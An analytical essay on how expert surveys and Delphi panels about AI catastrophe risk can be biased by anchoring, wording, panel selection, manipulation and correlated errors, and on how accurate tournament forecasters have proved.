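None of these experiments involved people publicly known for a particular answer, as alignment researchers often are. The 22-person adversarial collaboration barely moved either group's median, so herding towards the opposing camp was evidently not a serious problem there, though participants may still have followed others in their own camp.

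### Anchors in memory and on the form

An expert who answers the same question twice can anchor on their own first answer, even without seeing anyone else's. Dalkey warned that remembering an earlier answer can make a judgement look more stable than it is. The pre-filled forms in the 272-expert study may have strengthened this effect. An organiser could measure the effect of pre-filling by using pre-filled forms for a random half of the panel and comparing how much each half changes its answers.

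Seeing other people's numbers before making an estimate can strongly affect that estimate. In an experiment described in National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, 82 visitors to a university open day guessed how many sweets were in a jar. Their median guess was 751, and the jar held 752. Other visitors first heard the previous person's guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all the earlier guesses. The medians in these groups ranged from 882 to 1,109, or 17% to 47% too high. Delphi panels avoid this by asking for a private answer first, but most alignment researchers have probably read somebody else's P(doom) before joining their first panel.

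The response format can matter much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks, according to Hadshar and the institute. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of low probabilities and asked for odds instead. Their estimates of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

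The follow-up changed two things, so people may have anchored on the examples, or they may have found it easier to express a tiny chance as odds than as a percentage with many zeros. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and "1 in 10 million" on the other without having a definite probability in mind, and it isn't obvious which answer better reflects their view. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, in which the institute set out plans to test better ways of asking, explains that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. Asking about extinction may therefore raise the estimate.

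In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff argued that using odds would probably affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than the public's millionfold change could still be very large. If odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, as the commenter supposed, the tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. The disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

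These reductions are hypothetical, and the real ones may be far smaller. An organiser could easily test them by randomly giving half of an expert panel a percentage form and the other half an odds form, with no examples on either. Until someone does this, small differences between experts who answer "0.1%" and "1%" deserve little weight.

### When peers' changes of mind are the crux

Both groups in the 22-person study expected to learn more from whether people they trust had changed their minds by 2030 than from almost any other event, which could be a sign of deference.

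The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that participants may simply defer to their social or intellectual peers, but thinks they more likely treat those peers' opinions as evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen surprising evidence. A question about their future opinions can therefore cover many possible discoveries that nobody could list in advance.

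How sound this inference is depends on what else could change the peers' minds. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that alarming evidence about AI will appear by 2030. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the sceptic's peers will become much more worried, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5%. On learning that they have become more worried, the sceptic should raise the probability that such evidence exists from 10% to 57%:

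0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57

But if the peers follow intellectual fashions and have a 30% chance of becoming worried without such evidence, the probability should rise only to 18%. The same visible reaction from the sceptic would be sensible in the first case and excessive in the second.

Learning from peers' numbers is easier to distinguish from only moving towards them once the evidence is public. A participant who used peers' opinions only as a sign of unknown evidence should rely on them less after reading that evidence. An organiser could ask in advance, "What would your forecast be if your peers had changed their minds for reasons you had read and found weak?" Someone who would return to roughly their old forecast is mainly interested in the evidence. Someone who would still move a long way is deferring, which can be reasonable if the peers understand the subject better.

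In a community where experts all wait for each other to react, a discovery that would have persuaded each of them alone might change nobody's mind. Once a few prominent experts do change their views, others may follow them, and more may follow those, even if only the first few looked at the evidence.

The institute left it to future work to separate the two kinds of influence.

### Designs that separate learning from following

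An organiser could randomly divide a panel into four groups after the first round. One group would see nothing, another only the median and quartiles, another only reasons, and the last both. Suppose the standard deviation falls by two points in the group that sees nothing, by eight in the group that sees numbers and by four in the group that sees reasons. Second thoughts and outside news would account for about two points in each group, the numbers for another six and the reasons for another two. The numbers would then probably account for most of the convergence in an ordinary Delphi round with that panel.

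The reasons experts give can also reveal their numbers. A comment that catastrophe is "almost inevitable" shows roughly what its author answered, and nine worried comments next to one relaxed comment show which view the majority holds. To prevent this, the organiser would have to remove such phrases and show the same number of reasons from each side, however many people held each view.

The panel would also need to be large. In the 272-expert study, 125 people rated misalignment, which would leave about 31 in each group. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups' average changes would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. A study of that size could miss quite a large effect, so the organiser would probably have to combine results from several risks.

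Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by not using a live group. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, propose giving each participant a question, then a controlled set of other people's opinions, then a chance to answer again. They call a change "virtuous" if it improves the answer. In their own forecasting experiment, people were more likely to change their forecasts after seeing a small or large number of opinions than after seeing a number in between, but the number of opinions did not affect how much the changes improved the forecasts. This also suggests that how often people change their answers is a poor measure of how much they learn.

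Dalkey suggested a milder form of feedback, in which each panellist would see only their own percentile, such as "your answer was higher than 90% of the others", instead of the median. This would prompt outliers to reconsider without giving them a number to copy. It might work well for probabilities of catastrophe, where experts could easily come to see a published median as the respectable answer.

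Organisers can also ask people why they changed their answers. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* covers three cancer surveys in which patients and healthcare professionals rated the importance of various outcomes. Anyone whose rating crossed a threshold of importance could explain why. People often changed their ratings after putting themselves in someone else's position, which is neither herding nor learning a fact about the disease. Something similar could happen on an AI panel when someone from a large laboratory considers, from a small company's point of view, who should bear responsibility for a failure. People can still leave out of their explanations the influence of seeing a histogram of the group's answers.

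Experts who don't change their estimates may be informative too. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes improving a group's estimate by using how strongly each member resists influence. This should work if people resist because they know more, as Dalkey's holdouts perhaps did. On questions about AI catastrophe, the method could just as well give extra weight to people who have staked their careers on an answer.

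A panel could test whether the experts who hold out are more accurate by also asking questions that will resolve within a year, such as how an interpretability tool will do in a test, since nobody can check this on the catastrophe question. If the holdouts are more accurate on those questions, the theory of errors applies to alignment experts at least in the short run. If they are no more accurate than the rest, an organiser has little reason to expect feedback to improve the panel's forecasts for 2100.

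## What organisers and participants can do to the result

A Delphi organiser can mislead a panel deliberately, by inventing a median, or accidentally, by picking an unrepresentative panel or asking an ambiguous question. The published numbers may look the same either way. The difference matters mainly for prevention, because an honest organiser will usually adopt a better procedure once someone points it out, while a dishonest one will follow it only if outsiders can check. Participants can also distort a result by exaggerating, bringing in allies or answering twice, but organisers have more opportunities because they choose the participants, write the questions and prepare the summaries.

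### Choosing the experts

RAND's researchers never settled on a test of expertise. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) lists their suggestions, which included standing among peers, years of experience and panellists' ratings of themselves. Dalkey warned that standing among peers might reflect only how much someone had published. Another critic, Johnston, argued that the most eminent people in a field are in tune with its present because they helped to shape it, but are not necessarily the best guides to its future.

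Safety researchers and academics clearly differ on AI risk, as their answers to Field's question about turning off a misbehaving AI showed. Some early comparisons, however, suggest that the choice of panellists hardly matters. Bedford asked 26 experts and 25 housewives about the future of communications services in the home, and found few differences. Welty repeated a Delphi study of 58 senior scientists and administrators with engineering students, and later with sociology students, and found that neither group differed significantly from the original panel. But with panels as small as Bedford's, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about 27 points, so a large gap could go unnoticed.

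A sensible invitation list can still produce a lopsided panel, because some people are keener to answer than others. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an influential survey by Müller and Bostrom on when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. Only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was also the keenest to complete the survey. People who attend such a conference probably expect general AI sooner than other researchers do.

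A survey's response rate doesn't show whether one side of a disagreement replied more often than the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the first AI Impacts survey replied, or 21%. Suppose a field is evenly divided between worried and relaxed researchers, and 30% of the worried ones reply but only 15% of the relaxed ones. The overall response rate will be 22.5%, and two thirds of the respondents will be worried. If both groups reply at 22.5%, the overall rate will be the same but the sample will be balanced. An organiser could tell the two cases apart by asking people who decline the survey a single question about how worried they are.

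Referrals can make the imbalance worse. For example, a panel might have 60 worried and 40 relaxed members, whose nominees share their nominator's view 80% of the time. If the worried members nominate three people each and the relaxed members one, 152 of the 220 nominees will be worried, or 69%. The 272-expert Delphi study also used referrals, but its organisers reported how they recruited people, so readers can at least judge the panel. Sackman had complained that Delphi reports often did not describe the panel.

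### Wording the question

The largest known wording effect in surveys about AI comes from two descriptions of nearly the same event. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For each question, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%:

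| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, then named an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured employers replacing their workers, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

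The form of the answer also affected the result. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would reach set probabilities, including 50%, and the other half gave its probability by set years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The researchers weighted the two equally because they didn't know which was more accurate. Without falsifying anything, an organiser who wanted to alarm people could have used only the first format and reported 2040, while one who wanted to reassure them could have asked only about occupations and reported 2116.

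Respondents gave these dates in 2023 or earlier, so they record past expectations. The changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates because the wording stayed the same. Both 50% dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so researchers' expectations probably did too.

Comparisons between surveys that use different definitions are much less reliable. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, so respondents could, without contradicting themselves, give it a much earlier date than a definition that requires "every task".

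An organiser can also influence answers by choosing the range of a scale. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, describe an experiment by Ostrom and Upshaw in which people played judges. Those who considered themselves relatively harsh gave sentences averaging four years when the scale ran from 1 to 5 years, and 21 years when it ran from 1 to 25. They seem to have chosen a position near the top of the scale rather than a number of years. Someone who considers themselves "fairly worried" about AI might do the same with a slider, and give a lower probability if it stops at 20% than if it stops at 100%.

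### Reporting answers that nobody gave

Scheibe and colleagues also tested what happens when organisers give participants false feedback. A class of transport planners rated the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical road scheme on a nine-point scale, over four rounds. After the first round, the organisers showed them a false chart for the goal of minimising construction and operating costs, with the average rating moved far from its true value. They picked this goal because the class seemed to agree about it and would probably be surprised by the chart.

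A number of the planners moved towards the false average in the second round, rather than ignoring the chart or exaggerating in the opposite direction to pull the average back. The organisers then showed them the true second-round results, and by the third round most of the shift had disappeared. A slight downward shift remained, with the goal's average falling from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth.

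The researchers attributed this remaining shift to their deception, but it may have had other causes. The average rating of another goal, for which participants received honest feedback throughout, changed by 0.90 points over the same four rounds. The temporary shift is better evidence that false feedback changes ratings. It is also more worrying, because an organiser who stopped after two rounds would have published the shifted ratings.

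The recovery depended on the organisers telling the truth again. The planners probably learned from the real second-round answers that their original view was less unusual than they had thought. They could not have learned this if the organisers had falsified every summary. But the planners were rating an imaginary road, and the false chart came without any written reasons. Alignment researchers who have thought about a question for years might change their answers less, or might ask why such a surprising average came with no arguments.

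Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) ran a Delphi exercise with 98 graduate students and found that the more dogmatic students changed more of their answers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible explanation is that dogmatic people look for an authority to follow and, with no other available, treated the group's median as one. If so, dogmatism would do little to stop participants from being swayed by a median the organisers had invented.

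### Writing, screening and showing statements in Polis

A Polis organiser has less control than a Delphi organiser because participants can add their own statements, but the organiser still writes the first ones. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening the vote. In the median conversation, these made up about 18% of the final list. In 61% of conversations, the organiser also added statements after voting began.

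The choice of statements can determine what the map shows. An organiser might write ten versions of the claim that AI will become dangerous soon, and two versions of a claim about s-risks. If people vote the same way on every version of a claim, and each statement divides them equally, the first topic will account for five times as much of the variation in votes as the second. The map's main axis will therefore run from people who expect danger soon to people who don't, however strongly they disagree about s-risks. Participants could create the same effect by submitting near-copies of one statement.

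The organiser can also reject statements. Of the 115 conversations whose approval policy is known, 59 showed participants' statements only after the organiser had approved them. Nobody tells participants whether the organiser accepted their statement. In the median open-ended conversation, organisers rejected 30% of the statements participants submitted.

Gelauff found little sign that organisers were suppressing dissent. Rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew about nine points less agreement than comparable ones, mainly because more people passed on them, which suggests that many were unclear or off topic. This comparison can't cover statements that an organiser blocked before anyone voted, and a dishonest organiser would probably block statements at that stage.

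The software also affects the result in ways that most organisers never see. It automatically records the author of a statement as agreeing with it and gives the author no way to change that vote, even though people sometimes submit a claim to see who will reject it. Gelauff predicted authors' views from their other votes and estimated that 18.5% of them disagreed with what they had submitted. His method is too rough for that figure to be reliable, but a single automatic vote can matter in a small group. If six of the other 13 members of a panel support a statement, the author's automatic vote turns a minority into an even split.

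A formula then decides which statements people are most likely to see. For a statement with S votes, of which A are "agree" and P are "pass", the software calculates

a = (A + 1) / (S + 2) and p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map. The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes arrive. Small and colleagues designed the formula to use people's time well by favouring statements that are new, may build consensus or help to place participants on the map.

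Agreement raises a, but disagreement doesn't. Take an agreed and a rejected statement with ten votes each and the same E. If all ten people agreed, a is 11/12. If all ten disagreed, a is 1/12. Everything else in the formula is equal, so the ratio is 11, and squaring it gives 121. At thirty votes, the ratio is 31 and the advantage is 961. The same calculation gives the priority of other statements after ten votes:

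| Votes | a | 1 − p | Priority compared with ten agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agree | 11/12 | 11/12 | 1 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 6/12 | 11/12 | 1/3.4 |
| 2 agree, 8 disagree | 3/12 | 11/12 | 1/13 |
| 10 disagree | 1/12 | 11/12 | 1/121 |
| 10 pass | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/14,641 |

A statement that divides the groups can make up some of this disadvantage, because its E is usually higher. A statement with two supporters out of ten would need 1 + E to be 3.7 times as large to match the statement that everyone supports. The case in the bottom row is probably the most serious for alignment research. If the first ten voters sensibly pass on a technical claim about interpretability, the few specialists who could judge it may never see it.

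The formula was not used until January 2018, and a bug disabled it from March 2025 to July 2026, so all statements had equal priority in those periods. Comparing conversations from those periods with others could show whether the formula helps explain why 82% of statements attract more agreement than disagreement. Organisers can largely avoid the formula's effect by keeping the list short enough for participants to vote on every statement, since the order then doesn't change which statements they see.

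### Exaggeration and allies

A participant who knows how an organiser will combine the answers can choose a number for its effect on the result. Suppose five experts honestly put the chance of some AI disaster at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The organiser might report the mean, the median or the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean when answers differ by several orders of magnitude.

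| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 13.4% | 10% | 9.0% |
| The expert at 30% says 100% | 27.4% | 10% | 11.5% |
| The expert at 2% says 0.0001% | 13.0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Everyone is honest, but two allies join and say 100% | 38.1% | 20% | 17.9% |

Worried experts can raise the mean by exaggerating, but relaxed experts can barely lower it, because no estimate can go below zero. With the geometric mean, relaxed experts have more influence by exaggerating than worried ones do. Neither group can move the median by exaggerating, because their estimates are already on the side they want to pull it towards.

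The median offers less protection against a group of allies. If 125 people have rated a risk and 25 recruits join, all with very high answers, the median rises to what was the 60th percentile. Rules for consensus can be even easier to exploit. If consensus requires 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median, 14 recruits who answer outside that range can block it, even if all 125 original members gave the same answer.

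Participants can recruit allies in good faith. A researcher who thinks, perhaps correctly, that a panel has too few sceptics might encourage sceptical colleagues to volunteer. The organiser would see the same pattern of sign-ups as in a campaign to skew the result. Setting quotas in advance for each subfield or type of employer would help, although someone would have to defend the quotas.

### Duplicate accounts and answers from language models

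In an open poll, one person can also vote as several participants. Polis normally recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so anyone who deletes the cookie can return as a new participant. The median participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes, and the software usually includes anyone with at least seven votes in its analysis. At that pace, one person could add about one included participant per minute.

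Fake participants could do the most damage by forming a group of their own, because the consensus score counts a fake group the same way as a real one. Suppose 40 real people all support a statement and 15 fake accounts reject it. If the software puts the fake accounts in a separate group, the statement's consensus score will be 41/42 × 1/17, or about 0.06. Without the fake accounts, and with the real people in two groups of 20, it would be 21/22 × 21/22, or about 0.91.

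Language models make this kind of fraud easier, because they can write varied comments as well as vote. They can also affect a survey without fraud, since an expert who has to enter more than 200 ratings, as the average panellist in the 272-expert study did, might ask an AI assistant to draft them and correct only a few.

Answers written by language models could make researchers appear to agree more than they do. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kauk revisited, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The language models he tested tended towards 10%. If models wrote a fifth of the answers to such a survey and all said 10%, the mean would fall to 15.0%. The median would rise to 10%, or to the 62.5th percentile of the human answers if that is lower. The mean and median would move closer together, and the answers would look less divided,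 although no researcher had changed their mind. Because the models draw partly on what people have already written about AI risk, the survey would also count some published opinions twice.

### A small field where people know each other

When an organiser personally invites 14 alignment researchers, there is little risk of fake accounts, but with so few participants each answer has more effect on the result. On CaML's scale from −5 to +5, one panellist switching from one end to the other would move the mean by about 0.7 points, enough to turn a slight lean into a neutral result.

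The panellists also have more to lose. A researcher at an AI company might understate a danger in the company's own products, or decline the invitation. The pressure can go the other way at an organisation that raises money by warning about AI, where an employee who answers 0.1% would have to explain such a low figure to colleagues. People who have published an estimate may not want to contradict it. Some of this bias is not deliberate. In an early study of forecasts about social events, cited by OBrien, Cantril thought that people who relied on their own frame of reference were rarely objective, because of their "ego-involvement".

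Anonymity helps only if nobody can work out who said what. The 272-expert study included nine people from frontier AI companies. If a study like that published its results by employer, country and specialism, a manager could probably recognise some of the answers. An organiser could measure how being named affects people's answers by telling a random half of the panel that their names will appear beside their answers, then comparing the two halves. But some people would refuse to take part on those terms, which could bias the comparison.

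Another option is to make each answer ambiguous. For a sensitive yes-or-no question, such as "Has your employer ignored a serious safety problem?", each panellist secretly tosses a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads and say yes if it lands tails. A yes reveals little about the person who gave it. If the true share is x, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5x, so 65% saying yes implies that x is 30%.

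Small groups most need this method, known as randomised response, but it only works well with many participants. With 100 people and a true share of 30%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with 9 for a direct question. With nine people it's more than 60 points, which makes the answer useless.

### What the defences cost

Verifying identities prevents duplicate accounts, but it can discourage people who fear their employers from taking part. Small and colleagues describe options for linking a Polis conversation to social media accounts or to an organiser's own login system. For an expert panel, it would be better for someone outside the organising team to check each person's identity and issue a single-use code, so that the organiser sees answers but not names. Panellists would still have to trust the person with the list, which might reasonably worry anyone who has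 seen a confidential survey leak.

Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration but can hide a sincere minority. If three quarters of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 7% and the rest put it at 65%, the median is 7%, the same as if everyone had said 7%. Publishing the full distribution alongside the median shows the minority, but also lets exaggerated answers influence readers again. Asking people with extreme answers for their reasons helps distinguish sincere answers from exaggerated ones, because a good argument is harder to invent than a number. However, it also puts more pressure on outliers, as in any Delphi round.

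Open data is probably the best protection against a dishonest summary, since anyone can recalculate the median. Because organisers had released the votes and the developers had published the code, Gelauff could show that the number of groups in a Polis conversation depends on the method. But a long set of answers can identify a person even without a name. Five ratings on a five-point scale have 3,125 possible combinations, more than eleven for every member of a panel of 272. A colleague who remembers five of someone's ratings might well be able to find the rest. Releasing the answers to each question separately would prevent this, but nobody could then study which beliefs go together.

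Panellists could also check the results themselves if the organiser gave each of them a secret code and published a list of codes and answers after every round. They could then confirm their own answers and recalculate the median, which would have exposed the false chart in the transport study. However, an employer could demand a panellist's code to see how they answered, so this protection against a dishonest organiser suits superforecasters and independent academics better than staff at AI companies.

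Having both sides draft the questions takes time. Even after weeks of work, the best question in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk left the meaning of "avoiding shutdown" open. A quicker method is to let each side write its own version and give each version to a random half of the panel. If the answers match, the wording probably doesn't matter much. If they differ as widely as the dates for tasks and occupations did, the organiser should report both. Each version gets only half of the answers, so its margin of error grows by about 40%. That matters little in a survey of thousands, but a panel of 14 would have only seven people answering each version, so its organiser would do better to spend the time on agreeing the wording.

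## Whether agreement among experts is evidence of truth

Even if an organiser is honest and picks a varied panel, the members may all agree and all be wrong. This matters less for some methods than for others. Deliberative polls and opinion clustering describe what people think, so both can succeed even if every opinion is mistaken. Argument maps and adversarial collaborations mostly show where a disagreement lies, not who is right. Organisers claim to get close to the truth mainly when they combine forecasts, as in a forecasting tournament or a conventional Delphi panel. Readers can easily take the other methods' results as evidence of truth too, for example by treating a statement that every Polis group supports as an established fact.

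### The jury theorem

The classic argument that agreement is evidence comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose n people vote yes or no on a question, each has a probability p of being right, and their votes are independent. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe results of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracy tends to produce correct decisions.

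The theorem applies only if the question has one right answer and everyone understands it in the same way. The question of whether s-risks matter more than existential risks may not have a single right answer, since it depends partly on values.

The voters also have to be right more often than wrong. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. Experts probably do better than a coin toss on most factual questions in their field, but nobody can yet check this for a claim such as "ordinary training will give advanced AIs dangerous goals".

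Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. Suppose nine out of ten experts say that a safety technique works. If they judged independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, each vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of eight votes multiplies them by 1.5^8, or about 26. But if the nine all relied on the same study, and would have said the opposite had the study come out differently, they count as one vote. The tenth expert, who used other data, cancels that vote, leaving the odds unchanged.

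In an earlier paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Experts are competent largely because they have studied the same evidence, which is also why they make the same mistakes. Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer on eight questions out of ten, giving each expert a 70% chance of being right, and is misleading on the other two, where the chance is 20%. Each expert is then right 60% of the time on average. Condorcet's formula implies that a very large panel with this average would almost never be wrong, but this panel would almost certainly be wrong on both misleading questions. Its members would agree at least as firmly on those two as on the other eight.

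### How many independent experts a panel contains

Averaging numerical estimates cancels errors only when some experts estimate too high and others too low, but it doesn't require each expert to be right more than half the time. If the true risk is 20% and two experts say 10% and 30%, the average is exactly right. If they say 10% and 14%, the average is still eight points too low.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

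σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m fully independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 272 experts whose errors correlate at 0.2, this is 272 / (1 + 271 × 0.2) = 272 / 55.2, or about 4.9. The result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between errors | 272 experts count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 |
| 0.01 | 73 |
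| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors, so with a correlation of 0.2, a thousand experts would count as fewer than five. Recruiting people with different backgrounds helps more than adding similar experts. If 270 experts belong to one school of thought and their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as about two. If they come from five equally large schools, with the same correlation inside each school and none between them, they count as about ten.

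Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors are correlated in forecasts of AI catastrophe. The correlation can't be estimated from the answers to a single question, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves their spread unchanged. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.2, a margin of error calculated from the spread of 272 answers would be about 3 points, but the real margin would be about 22. The confidence intervals in the 272-expert Delphi study therefore show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

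Combined forecasts often do well in practice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Delphi's accuracy record

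Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels beat simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

The evidence from the comparison with simple averages is fairly strong. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence against meetings is much weaker. Counting wins also doesn't measure their size, and researchers may have been less likely to publish failures.

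Many of the studies used students, and many asked almanac questions, as Dalkey's did. Students guessing how many telephones a continent has are likely to make varied errors, some of which cancel out, and a few students may know something useful. Alignment experts have mostly read the same papers, and none of them knows the answer. The studies therefore support using Delphi instead of a plain average when knowledge is scattered across a panel, but they provide little evidence about questions where the whole panel could share a mistake.

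### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts about AI offer a more relevant test, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best-known attempt to collect them from both experts and generalists. From June to October, its 169 participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved to mixed teams, and then read another team's reasoning before settling on their answers. Some of the 172 questions were due to resolve within two years, and others were about the year 2100. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

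At the end, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

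Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider why four months of discussion achieved so little. The result makes more sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views than if they weighed every new argument impartially, and if they did so more freely on questions that would not be resolved soon enough to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late.

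Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. They had exchanged written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, which left fewer experts to persuade anyone. But the later 22-person study used video calls and still barely changed either group's views, so the format is unlikely to be the main reason.

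The experts' agreement with one another also deserves less weight as evidence. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter added that experts willing to spend months on such a tournament may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Both factors would make the experts' errors more correlated than those of a random sample of specialists.

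### What the resolved questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
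| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the four ratios suggests that the outcomes were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But this calculation treats the four results as independent, and one development, the rapid improvement of language models, probably drove them all. If they count as a single test, the typical ratio is only about 2.8.

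The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may owe something to a general expectation of fast change as well as to knowledge of AI.

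Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, so many of their errors cancelled out. The median still didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. On the AI questions, most people erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could cancel little of the error.

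### Eighteen months of faster progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts made since early 2025. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

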